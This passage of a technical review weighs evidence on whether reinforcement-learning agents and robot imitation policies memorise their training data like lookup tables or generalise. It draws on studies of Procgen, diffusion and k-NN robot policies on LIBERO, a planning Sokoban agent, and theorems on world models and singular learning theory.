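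*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still reports a gap between training and test performance in all 16 Procgen games for PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. But the usual test allows only 200 easy or 500 hard training levels, and earlier experiments had already found strong overfitting in that range. The gap therefore does not show that agents with more varied training would fail to generalise. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that agents generalise well when simulated training data are diverse enough, but overfit more when they observe natural images.

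### Where the likeness to diffusion models ends

Diffusion models and agents both memorise small training sets and generalise from large ones, and either kind of network may generalise even when it has enough capacity to memorise. But long training pushes a diffusion model towards copying, because the empirical score has a lower training loss than the true score. By contrast, an agent's policy that plays every possible level perfectly also earns the highest possible return on the training levels, so the reward does not favour replacing it with a memorised one.

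The maze experiments fit this difference. A few agents with small training sets got worse on new mazes as training continued, but many others, especially those with larger sets, performed equally well throughout very long training. The agents showed no delayed switch comparable to that of diffusion models, which start to copy their training data after a time proportional to the size of the training set.

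The results also rule out the simplest kind of memory, which is averaging over similar screens. A CoinRun screen contains 12,288 numbers, and 16,000 levels are too few to cover that many dimensions. The agents must use a much more compact description of the screen, but they could still look up similar situations within it. Average scores on new levels cannot show whether they do. A more informative test would be whether agents fail mainly on the new levels least similar to any training level.

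### Learning to navigate from bad actions

*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Song, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with behaviour cloning in Habitat, a simulator of real building interiors. The agent receives the view in front of it and the direction and distance of its goal. Song trained both kinds of agent in four buildings, with 2,000 pairs of starting points and goals in each. The cloned agent learnt from the shortest route for each pair, and the reinforcement-learning agent learnt from its own attempts, using PPO.

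Song measured success rate and SPL, which multiplies each success by the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. An agent that always arrives but travels 25% further than necessary has a success rate of 100% and an SPL of 80%.

On routes from the training set, the cloned agent scored about 96% on both success rate and SPL, while PPO's SPL was 13 points lower. PPO beat the cloned agent on both measures on new routes in the same buildings, where it succeeded 96.75% of the time, and in 14 new buildings. When Song gave the cloned agent another 2,000 demonstrations per building, it nearly matched PPO's SPL on new routes and in new buildings, but its success rate was still well below PPO's.

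Song's explanation is that reinforcement learning joins pieces of earlier attempts, most of them failures, into new routes. The corridor robot does this, but it is less clear that PPO does. Value iteration joins episodes because it calculates the value of one state from the stored value of the next. According to Song's formulas, PPO instead used the rewards that followed each action, minus a baseline, as in REINFORCE.

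A simpler explanation is that PPO had practice at recovering from mistakes. The cloned agent saw only perfect routes, so it had no examples of what to do after a wrong turn. PPO often made mistakes, and after each step it received a reward based on how much closer it had moved to the goal, using distances the simulator computed from a map. Without this part of the reward, the agent failed completely. Both explanations support the claim that bad actions are useful for learning, but only Song's requires the agent to combine stored routes. One could distinguish between them by giving the cloned agent demonstrations that start where its own mistakes lead.

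### When the best policy for training is wrong for new levels

Perfect play on the training levels can be the wrong goal. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map. Standard training favours the map because the robot can learn the maps of its training zoos perfectly. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows.

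One experiment used a guessing game with pictures of clothing. The agent guesses which of ten categories a picture belongs to, loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. A standard agent learnt one answer per picture, which is optimal on the training pictures. When its answer for a new picture was wrong, it repeated that answer indefinitely. An agent that tried the next most likely category after each mistake scored the same on the training pictures and much better on new ones.

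Suppose the first guess is right for 80% of new pictures and the game stops after 20 guesses. An agent that keeps repeating its first guess loses an average of 4 points per picture, while one that tries the other nine categories in random order loses an average of 1.

Each picture determines the right answer, but the agent has seen too few pictures to know the rule that connects them to categories. Ghosh and colleagues treat the unknown rule as a hidden variable. Many possible environments agree with the training data, and at test time the agent doesn't know which one it is in. They prove that, if the prior probabilities of the environments are right, the expected test return equals the return in this partially observed task. The best policy for this task may need to remember what it has tried or act at random, even though a fully observed task always has an optimal policy that does neither.

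A larger memory of training pictures would not solve this problem, because the agent also needs a way to respond when its memory is wrong. The argument may explain why extra randomness during training helped Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun agents more than standard remedies for overfitting did, such as penalties on large weights. In Zhang and colleagues' mazes, random starts helped only a little, and agents could still memorise random rewards. An agent trained with randomness may therefore learn to recover from mistakes and still memorise. Ghosh and colleagues trained several policies together to approximate the best behaviour under this uncertainty, which improved test scores on several Procgen games.

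### What can theory guarantee?

*Representation Convergence* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for environments that differ only in appearance. The bound improves as the policy becomes less sensitive to irrelevant features and as Z, the probability that a random environment is one of the training environments, approaches 1. One term subtracts 2r(1 − Z)/(1 − γ), where r is the largest possible reward per step. When Z is close to zero, this term is nearly the entire range of possible returns, so the bound guarantees almost nothing, even for a policy that ignores appearance completely and would perform equally well everywhere. CoinRun has about four billion levels, so Z was still only about 4 in a million when the gap closed at 16,000 training levels.

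PAC-Bayes bounds are another approach. They apply to a distribution over policies, and the guarantee gets weaker the further training moves that distribution from one fixed beforehand. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average return is no more than

√( R² τ (KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(√2/δ)) / (T(1 − γ²)) )

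below the average in T recorded episodes, when the episodes are long. R is the largest reward per step, and μ and ρ are the distributions over policies before and after training. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps before the agent's starting point stops mattering.

With R = 1, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05, 1,000 episodes, a mixing time of 10 and a KL divergence of 100, the allowance is 7.2, out of a maximum return of 100. If the KL divergence is 10,000, the allowance rises to 71 and the guarantee is nearly useless. A policy that stores a lot of detail from its training data would tend to have a large divergence. The data requirement grows as 1/(1 − γ), whereas an earlier bound's requirement grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴. At γ = 0.99, the earlier bound needs a million times as much data, ignoring constants.

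Zitouni and colleagues tested the bound on four simulated robots. The bound became informative within 100,000 steps for one of them, a running robot called HalfCheetah, and tightened as training continued. But they had to estimate the mixing time from how quickly the correlation between rewards faded, and an estimate that is too low makes the bound too optimistic.

The bound covers new episodes of the same task. If an agent trains on 500 fixed levels, the bound covers new attempts at those 500, which the agent could pass by memorising the levels. The bound would cover new levels only if every training episode used a newly generated one, and the CoinRun agents trained on unlimited levels already had almost no gap between training and test performance.

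## Are robot policies trained on demonstrations lookup tables?

Some robot policies behave much like lookup tables, especially diffusion policies trained on a few dozen demonstrations, but it is much less certain that they work by looking up stored cases. A diffusion policy is a diffusion model that generates short sequences of robot actions, called action chunks, from the robot's camera images. Like reinforcement-learning agents, these policies choose actions, but they learn by imitation, so their memorisation is not evidence about agents trained on reward.

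### Thirty cups

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, argue that diffusion policies memorise a table of actions, and that this helps them. They wanted to explain why the robots perform well despite the way the policies are trained. Developers typically train these networks, which often have over 100 million weights, on only 50 to 200 demonstrations. They also keep training after the test loss has risen, which normally signals overfitting.

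He and colleagues recorded 30 demonstrations of a robot arm grasping a cup. The cup stood in a different place each time, and the places were evenly spread except for an empty square in the middle. The policy received pictures from a fixed camera and from one on the robot's wrist. To measure copying, they compared the robot's path τ with the demonstrated paths:

S = 1 − d(τ, τ₁) / d(τ₁, τ₂)

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the closest and second-closest demonstrations, and d is the average distance between matching points on two paths. An exact replay scores 1, and a path halfway between the two demonstrations scores 0.5.

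When the cup stood between trained positions, the robot closely followed one of the four nearest demonstrations instead of blending them. The researchers also moved the cup slowly across the empty square and out of the fixed camera's view, added other objects and changed the lighting. Each time, the robot repeated a demonstration almost exactly, even when they replaced the fixed camera's picture with one of a cat or a dog. With unfamiliar pictures, it tended to repeat the same one or two demonstrations.

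He and colleagues stress that the score shows whether a movement copies a demonstration, not whether it is right. It can also hide small corrections. If the two closest demonstrations are 8 cm apart, a path 0.8 cm from one of them still scores 0.9, and 0.8 cm could decide whether the gripper closes on the cup. The cat and dog pictures are good evidence that the policy has memorised actions, but weaker evidence that it searches the training pictures for the most similar one, because a cat doesn't resemble any of them.

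### What the training loss leaves open

Training adds noise to the actions but not to the camera pictures. The loss therefore determines the best output for every noisy action, but only when it is paired with a recorded picture. If each picture occurs once, the best output is the action chunk recorded with it, whatever the noise. Gu and colleagues created the same situation when they gave every CIFAR-10 image its own label. For a new picture, the output depends on how the network generalises from the recorded ones.

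Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, fill it with a kernel. Their policy has no neural network. It estimates the clean action from a noisy action a and an observation z as

D(a, z) = Σᵢ wᵢ aᵢ, with wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖a − aᵢ‖² / 2σ² − ‖z − zᵢ‖² / 2h²)

where aᵢ and zᵢ are the recorded actions and observations. This is the kernel-weighted average with a second distance added. As the noise σ goes to zero, the sampler ends on one recorded action, and it favours those recorded in similar situations. It therefore passes an obstacle on one side, where an ordinary average of left and right swerves would steer straight at it. Mishra and Manchester also add some smoothing, so that the policy can blend actions that are close together.

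They tested the formula on simulated tasks in which the policy receives the positions of objects instead of pictures. These are the scores in per cent, with a trained diffusion policy (the transformer version) for comparison:

| Task | Nearest recorded action | Kernel formula | Trained diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 63 | 80 | 79 |
| Square | 14 | 80 | 89 |
| Transport | 1 | 59 | 84 |
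| Can | 2 | 29 | 100 |
| Tool hang | 7 | 20 | 87 |

The formula needed half a second of preparation for the block-pushing task, while training the network took over four hours. When the block was in the top left of the screen, both could get stuck repeating similar movements, which Mishra and Manchester attribute to sparse data. But the formula did much worse than the network on the last two tasks, so the network must either use a much better measure of similarity or do something other than average recorded actions.

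### An explicit lookup table

He and colleagues also built a lookup table on purpose. They took an image network pretrained on photographs and trained it further by contrastive learning, in which the network learned to give two altered versions of the pictures from the same recorded moment similar codes, and to give other moments different codes. The robot computes a code for its current situation, finds the most similar stored code and carries out the actions recorded with it. If no stored code is similar enough, the program reports that the situation is unfamiliar.

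With the cup in the trained positions, the lookup table and the diffusion policy both succeeded every time. The table took about 0.009 seconds to choose its actions and occupied 45.5 MB, compared with 2.65 seconds and 5.3 GB for the diffusion policy. A table that compared raw pixels also identified the right demonstration every time but completed the task in only 63% of attempts.

The table does as well as the policy in trained positions, so a table is enough there, but a policy that had learnt a general rule for reaching would succeed there too. In a workshop version of the paper, He and colleagues add that their table will probably not scale well to large datasets.

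The 2026 conference version, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, compares three kinds of policy trained on the same data. The diffusion policy replayed demonstrations, and its choice of action remained surprisingly robust in unfamiliar scenes. ACT, a transformer that also outputs action chunks, interpolated between demonstrations but performed poorly in unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, a large model with extensive pretraining, also interpolated but performed well in unfamiliar scenes. In their conference slides, He and colleagues describe GR00T's behaviour in those scenes as a mix of interpolation and memorisation. The three policies differ in architecture as well as pretraining, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pretraining, but it does show that training on 30 demonstrations does not make every network act as a lookup table.

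### A nearest-neighbour policy on LIBERO

Grachev and colleagues compared retrieval with vision-language-action models (VLAs) on a larger scale. A VLA takes camera pictures and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. It usually combines a pretrained vision-language network, called the backbone, with a smaller part that generates actions. In LIBERO, a popular benchmark, VLAs control a simulated robot arm, and several now succeed more than 95% of the time.

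Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, stored every second frame of 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations, about 137,000 in all, each with the action chunk that followed it. Their k-NN policy finds the k stored frames closest to the present situation, taking at most one from each demonstration, and outputs

â = Σᵢ αᵢ aᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/τ)

where dᵢ is the distance to frame i and τ now stands for a temperature, which controls how strongly the nearest frames dominate. With distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and τ = 0.1, the weights are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If the three demonstrators moved the gripper 3, 5 and 9 mm to the left, the robot moves it 3.7 mm. In the main version, k is 13 and the distance combines picture features, the arm's position, the instruction, the time and recent history.

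They ran 2,000 trials per policy on LIBERO. They also ran 420 trials on LIBERO-Plus, which changes things such as the camera angle, the wording of the instruction or the layout. These are the success rates of the k-NN policy and five of the nine VLAs they tested:

| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.7% | 85.5% | 12.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.5% | 82.6% | 14.9 |
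| k-NN, no policy training | 91.7% | 82.4% | 9.3 |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2% | 74.0% | 23.1 |
| SmolVLA | 82.2% | 27.9% | 54.3 |
| π0-FAST | 90.6% | 25.7% | 64.8 |

The k-NN policy had the smallest drop of the policies tested. Its gap to π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus is only 13 trials out of 420, so another sample of trials could reverse their order. Its lead over the weakest VLAs is far too large to be chance. Some of the public models also performed worse than their published results, as Grachev and colleagues note for SmolVLA.

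Removing parts of the policy shows what it depends on. With 10% of the demonstrations, or about four per task, it still succeeded in 77.4% of trials. Replaying the single nearest demonstration gave 78.6%, so averaging over neighbours adds about 13 points. Ignoring the instruction lowered success to 64.6%, mostly because of one group of tasks, where success fell from 97.6% to 8.8%. Comparing coarse pixels instead of features from a pretrained network gave 57.2%. With pixels, the policy failed every trial on ten tasks that share a scene with several small objects, but succeeded in about 76% of trials on the other tasks.

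### Solving, behaving and computing

There is stronger evidence that retrieval can solve a given benchmark than that learnt policies behave like retrieval, and the evidence that they compute by retrieval is weaker still, though the three claims are easy to conflate.

There is strong evidence that retrieval can solve most of LIBERO, so a high score there does little to show that a policy generalises. Grachev and colleagues are right to recommend reporting a retrieval baseline next to every VLA's score. But we can infer little from this about harder problems, because LIBERO has many demonstrations per task, and LIBERO-Plus mostly changes what the robot observes while leaving the required movements almost the same. Retrieval would do worse on a task that needed a movement nobody had demonstrated.

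The best evidence for the claim about behaviour is He and colleagues' diffusion policy, which replayed a single demonstration where a general rule would have blended several. Grachev and colleagues' evidence on VLAs is weaker. They compared each VLA's actions with the k-NN prediction at the states the VLA visited. The agreement (R²) ranged from 0.63 to 0.93, compared with 0.78 for real demonstrations kept out of the memory. The VLAs' actions were closer to the nearest training action than the actions in those held-out demonstrations were, with a median squared error 0.62 to 0.99 times as large.

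A policy can come this close to the demonstrations without copying any of them. If people's actions in a given situation vary around an average with variance v, the squared difference between two demonstrations is 2v on average, but between a demonstration and the average action it is only v. A policy that learnt the average action exactly would therefore typically score a ratio of about 0.5 without storing any demonstrations. It would also agree with the k-NN prediction better than a fresh demonstration does, because that prediction is an average too. These measurements show that VLAs stay near the demonstrated behaviour on LIBERO, as any good imitator would.

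The claim about computation has the least support. Grachev and colleagues ran the k-NN lookup on features from each VLA's own backbone. If the rest of the VLA performed a similar lookup on those features, the k-NN lookup and the full model should succeed about equally often. For π0-FAST on LIBERO-Plus, the lookup succeeded in 74.0% of trials and the full model in 25.7%. For π0 on LIBERO, the lookup succeeded in 17.9% and the full model in 71.9%. These VLAs do not seem to act by nearest-neighbour lookup on those features. But the test used one layer and heavily compressed its output, so it does not rule out a lookup elsewhere in the network.

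### How much work does the similarity measure do?

Retrieval success depends heavily on the similarity measure. When Grachev and colleagues kept the demonstrations and retrieval rule the same but changed which fine-tuned backbone supplied the features, success on LIBERO ranged from 17.9% to 95.0%. Fine-tuning on LIBERO raised success with Evo-1's features from 62.1% to 87.1%, but lowered it with π0's from 86.9%. On LIBERO-Plus, it improved retrieval for seven of the eight fine-tuned backbones. Much of what a VLA learns from demonstrations may therefore be which situations call for similar actions.

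The measure can come from a network that was never trained on robots. Features from a small network trained only to classify photographs gave 88.7% success with a simple version of the lookup. Grachev and colleagues then trained a linear transformation of these features to bring moments followed by similar actions closer together, and success rose to 93.0%. But this version also seems to use the fuller retrieval method of the 91.7% policy. If so, the transformation itself added only 1.3 points, about as much as chance could produce. It made no clear difference on LIBERO-Plus.

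The lookup-table hypothesis, that the policy retrieves the nearest demonstration, is testable if we fix the measure of nearness in advance. Almost any policy that repeats demonstrated actions will fit the hypothesis if we can choose the measure afterwards to suit it. A network that gives the same internal representation to every situation needing the same grasp has generalised over those situations, even if it then retrieves a stored grasp.

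### Adjusting what was retrieved

A policy can also consult its demonstrations at every step without being a lookup table. Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, train a network f to adjust each retrieved action to the present state s, and then average the results:

â(s) = (1/k) Σᵢ f(sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ − s)

The third input is the difference between the stored state and the present one. Suppose two demonstrators reached 20 cm and 30 cm for cups at those distances, and the cup is now at 35 cm. Averaging the stored actions gives 25 cm, and no weighted average with positive weights can exceed 30 cm. A network that has learnt to subtract the difference adds 15 cm to the first reach and 5 cm to the second, so both become 35 cm. Such a policy can produce actions outside the range of its stored ones, provided the learnt adjustment still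 holds there.

Pfeifer and colleagues report improvements of 15–46% over ordinary behaviour cloning on simulated walking and manipulation tasks, with both object positions and images as inputs. They attribute the gains to smoothing, since averaging over neighbours weakens any pattern in the policy that changes quickly from one state to the next. Such patterns make a robot unstable once it leaves the demonstrated states.

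The averaging is only approximately equivalent to adding a smoothness penalty to the loss, although they describe the two as equivalent. If μ measures how quickly a pattern changes between neighbours, averaging multiplies the pattern by 1 − μ, and a penalty of matching strength multiplies it by 1/(1 + μ). At μ = 0.1 these factors are 0.90 and 0.91. At μ = 1, averaging removes the pattern, while the penalty halves it.

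*Training-free Behavior Cloning* (2026) also corrects retrieved actions, but with a formula instead of a trained network. It fits a similarity measure to the demonstrations in seconds, whereas training a policy takes hours.

### Why do generative policies work?

He and colleagues credit memorisation for the success of diffusion policies. A more common explanation is that these policies can represent several good actions for the same situation, such as passing an obstacle on either side. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2026), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested explanations of this kind on standard imitation benchmarks. They built a much simpler policy that predicts actions by regression in two steps, without trying to fit the whole distribution of actions, and it performed essentially as well as policies based on flow matching. They conclude that fitting the distribution matters less than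 people commonly believe.

The k-NN results also support this. Grachev and colleagues' policy normally gives less weight to neighbours whose actions disagree with the majority. When they used a plain weighted average instead, success fell by only one point, so the neighbours' actions on LIBERO must rarely conflict in a way that makes their average useless.

Pan and colleagues' finding is compatible with the lookup-table hypothesis, since a regression policy can memorise too. If a situation occurs only once in the training data, the recorded action is the best output for both regression and diffusion. He and colleagues recorded one demonstration per cup position to avoid having several right answers. But Pan and colleagues' finding does weaken the link between robot policies and density estimation, because on these benchmarks a policy apparently needs only one good action per situation, while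 an image generator has to match a whole distribution.

### After further training with reward

Developers often train a policy on demonstrations first and on reward afterwards. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) studied how memorisation in the first stage affects the second. They trained two diffusion policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of a threading task, then compared their actions given the same new observations and the same noise. The actions became more alike at first and less alike later, as the faces did in Garnier-Brun and colleagues' experiment. Each policy's actions also moved closer to its own training demonstrations, relative to fresh ones. Simply learning the average action could explain this second result, but not why the two policies' actions became less alike.

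Later in training, the success rate per attempt often held steady or kept rising, while the chance of at least one success in many attempts fell. The policies became more reliable from starting positions they could already handle but lost their occasional successes from harder ones. When a policy trained on 680 demonstrations was tested on a real robot, an earlier version did better than a later one on both measures, although the test covered only 20 starting positions.

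Sun and colleagues then trained earlier and later versions on reward. The versions they compared started with similar success rates per attempt, but the earlier ones reached higher success with the same amount of practice. This was true both when reinforcement learning only added corrections to a frozen policy and when it changed the whole policy. The claim by He and colleagues that memorisation is beneficial may therefore hold for a robot used without further training in familiar conditions, but may not hold for one that will keep learning from reward. A robot that keeps learning needs some successes from hard positions.

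Sun and colleagues measured how often the policies succeeded after this second stage, but not how closely they still followed the demonstrations. Researchers could compute He and colleagues' similarity score before and after training on reward to see whether a policy that starts out replaying demonstrations stops doing so.

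## What do analyses of an agent's parameters and internals reveal?

At least one kind of agent trained on reward, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban, works out plans instead of recalling stored actions. Researchers have located these plans in the network's activations, altered them and traced how the weights produce them. Mathematical theories of agents cover more cases but are less useful for distinguishing planning from memory, because an agent that stores its experience can often meet the theories' conditions too.

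### Finding a plan in a Sokoban network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban well. In this game, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make a level impossible. The network uses a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, with three convolutional layers that keep a memory from one move to the next. It runs through these layers three times before each move (each run is called a tick). The network is model-free, meaning that its designers gave it neither a simulator of the game nor a procedure for searching through moves.

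Bush and colleagues used linear probes, which classify using a weighted sum of the agent's activations, to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Probes that used only the 32 activations at one square of one layer predicted both far better than probes that used the raw board. The predicted directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

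An agent that acts from habit is also predictable, so the probes alone do not show that this agent plans. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the agent's activations to represent the short route as never used and the first square of the long route as the way to go. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of trials, depending on the layer, when the change concerned its own path, and in 56–81% when it concerned a box's path. Changes of similar size based on untrained probes succeeded in 4–34%. Each type had 200 levels, but these were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

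The agent forms its plan over several ticks. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, it extends several routes at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and sometimes switches to a longer route when one turns out to be blocked. When they made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probes' predictions of its later moves kept improving.

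### How the weights extend a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that probes are hardly necessary. They examined the 96 channels of another network of the same design, each of which holds one activation for every square. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high activation at a square generally means that a box or the agent will later move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

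The network builds routes with its convolutional filters, or kernels. Where a "right" channel has a high activation, one kind of kernel raises the activation one square further along. Other kernels extend routes backwards from the target, and weaker ones extend them around corners. Obstacles produce negative activations, which the same kernels spread back along the route until it disappears and another can form. If there are two possible routes for one box, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger route remains active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

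The kernels therefore contain part of a model of the game, because they encode how each move changes a position. Using this knowledge, the researchers multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, and the network, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, then solved a 40 by 40 level. The explanation is incomplete because 21 channels have no clear function. The detailed analysis covers one network, although the main mechanisms also appear in four others.

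### Extra time on the same board

Taufeeque and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the network solves 4.7% more levels when it receives the first observation ten times before it acts. The board does not change between these repeats, so the network gains no new information. A policy that finds the most similar stored boards and averages their actions would produce the same output each time.

The gain occurs because routes take time to grow. If each tick adds three squares at each end of a route, a 12-square route joins up in two ticks, but a 30-square route takes five. The agent has to make its first move after three ticks, before the longer route is complete. If that move is a bad push, the level may already be lost.

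But some kinds of memory also improve when given more time. The corridor robot's value iteration gets better with each round, and an associative memory takes several steps to settle. The 4.7% gain therefore rules out a single lookup, but the agent could still be doing repeated lookups.

The analysis of the weights shows that the network applies the same few local rules at every square, even on a board 16 times as large as those in training. The rules give single moves, which the network has to assemble into a route. One could still call them a tiny lookup table, but not a memory of whole boards or whole solutions.

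It is unclear how common such planning is. Bush and colleagues found signs of it in a different network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent learns to plan in an ordinary environment. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained a recurrent network to find food and avoid predators in a 96 by 96 arena, which was replaced after every death. They could predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead with high accuracy from its internal state. The agent cannot have memorised where the food was, because each arena was new. But a habit of walking between known feeding places would also make its position predictable, and an extra training objective rewarded it for keeping track of its position. The study also lacked interventions like those in Sokoban, so it is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban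 work.

### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

A world model, in the sense used here, is an estimate of the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to pursue enough different goals must contain one. They assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, whose rules never change, and in which it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must succeed at every goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine each transition probability P to within

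√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.075 for goals of up to 100 steps and 0.0075 for goals of up to 10,000.

The proof infers the probability from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and the agent will push it ten times. Before it starts, the agent must choose one of two goals: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. "More than k" is the better choice when k = 6, with a 65% chance of success, but "at most k" is better when k = 7, with a 62% chance. A good agent therefore switches goals between k = 6 and k = 7, which indicates a probability near 0.7. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that agents only partly observe.

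These conditions are demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that for any δ below 1, a suboptimal deterministic agent that considers only the current state will miss the required success rate on some sufficiently long goal. They propose certifying individual transitions instead of the whole environment. The requirement may be looser in practice, since Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models of a random 20-state environment from agents that failed completely at some goals.

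Most game-playing agents train on one reward, so the theorem does not cover them. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that a policy optimal for a single reward does not contain full information about its environment. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next state does not need a world model.

Richens and colleagues say the theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it. So even where the theorem applies, it does not show that the agent plans. A huge table listing a good action for every goal and history would also encode a model. The theorem therefore sets a minimum on what a general agent must know, but that knowledge can consist of stored answers.

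### Remembering which environment it is in

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that has to work out which of several environments it is in. Memory here means what the agent retains from the current episode, not training examples stored in its weights. They assume that any good policy passes through the same state in two environments, and that the best action at that state depends on the environment. A policy that does well enough in both must then have a different distribution of memory contents at that state in each environment.

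The theorem also gives a lower bound on how much the agent's memory distributions must differ between the two environments. Suppose a good policy always reaches the shared state after five steps, the discount factor is 0.99, and a wrong action there reduces the return from that point by 0.5. If the agent's return is within 0.05 of the best in both environments, the total variation distance between the two memory distributions must be at least 0.79, out of a maximum of 1.

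A second theorem concerns world models. If the memory is also sufficient to predict the values of a rich enough set of test goals, one can approximately decode from it what each action will do next. Doing well on the original goals does not guarantee this.

Yamin and colleagues tested both theorems in a T-shaped corridor where the "up" and "down" controls were swapped in half the episodes. An agent without memory reached the requested end in 19% of episodes, compared with the 50% it would have achieved by always taking the same arm. An agent that received its last three observations and actions succeeded in 88%, and recurrent agents in 75–78%. On the first visit to the junction, the agents had no evidence of which controls were in force, and a probe of their activations did no better than chance. After agents with memory had tried an arm and come back, the probe identified the controls 97–100%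 of the time.

A lookup that uses only the current screen would fail here, but one that also compared recent moves could succeed. The result therefore shows what information an agent needs, but not how the agent turns it into actions.

### Simple policies first

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, ask which policies training favours. They extend singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning for models such as neural networks, in which some changes to the weights leave the behaviour unchanged. The regret G(w) of a network with weights w is the gap between its expected return and the best possible one. After n episodes, an idealised learner has the posterior

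p(w | data) ∝ exp(−n Gₙ(w)) φ(w)

where Gₙ is the regret estimated from those episodes and φ is the prior. The formula resembles the reward-tilted target of penalised reinforcement learning, but it is a distribution over weights instead of outputs.

A region of weights gets more probability if many settings in it do almost equally well. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this by how the volume of weights with regret within ε of a minimum shrinks as ε does, which is roughly as ε^λ. For a single weight w with regret w², keeping the regret below 0.0001 requires |w| < 0.01, and λ is ½. With regret w⁴, |w| < 0.1 is enough, and λ is ¼. The second solution needs less precision, so it counts as simpler in this theory.

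After n episodes, the posterior around a minimum is concentrated on weights within about 1/n of its regret, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). Multiplying by exp(−nG) and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

F ≈ nG + λ log n

The learner prefers the region with the lowest free energy, F. Suppose a simple policy has G = 0.1 and λ = 30, and a perfect one has G = 0 and λ = 130. After 1,000 episodes, their free energies are about 307 and 898, so the learner prefers the simple policy. After about 9,100 episodes, it switches to the perfect one. The proof requires that no episode, however lucky, can have a higher return than the best policy's expected return from the same starting state. This holds if actions have deterministic outcomes.

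Developers train networks by gradient descent, and Elliott and colleagues say that its exact relation to this posterior is an open problem. They use the theory to predict that training should proceed in stages, with λ rising whenever regret drops. To test this, they trained networks with REINFORCE to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. These are the average estimates of λ for 25 networks:

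| Stage | Behaviour | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Heads straight for the cheese | 329 |

The regret, which the researchers could calculate exactly, stayed level within each stage and fell sharply between stages, as the estimate of λ rose. They chose this setting because it produced the most runs with all three stages. In some other settings, the networks skipped the second stage. Late in the third stage, λ drifted down again while behaviour stayed the same, so λ also reflects how the network represents a policy.

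A table with a separate entry for each of the 14,520 possible states would have improved one entry at a time. A kernel-weighted policy whose bandwidth shrank during training would be closer to what happened, since it would also start with the same average action in every state. But this alone would not explain the long plateaus and sudden changes.

### Is the theory's limit realistic?

The post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that singular learning theory describes a limit that real networks do not approach. The theory fixes the number of weights and lets the amount of data grow without bound. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to approach the limit grows exponentially with the number of weights.

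The limit is also sensitive to tiny changes in the regret function. If the regret were w⁴ + 0.000001w² instead of w⁴, the theory would give λ = ½ instead of ¼. But the extra term matters only when |w| is below about 0.001, where the regret is around 10⁻¹² or less, so the learner would behave as if λ were ¼ until n reached about a trillion. The post describes two supervised-learning problems, modular addition and approximating a matrix by simpler ones, in which the theory's prediction fails even as a first approximation.

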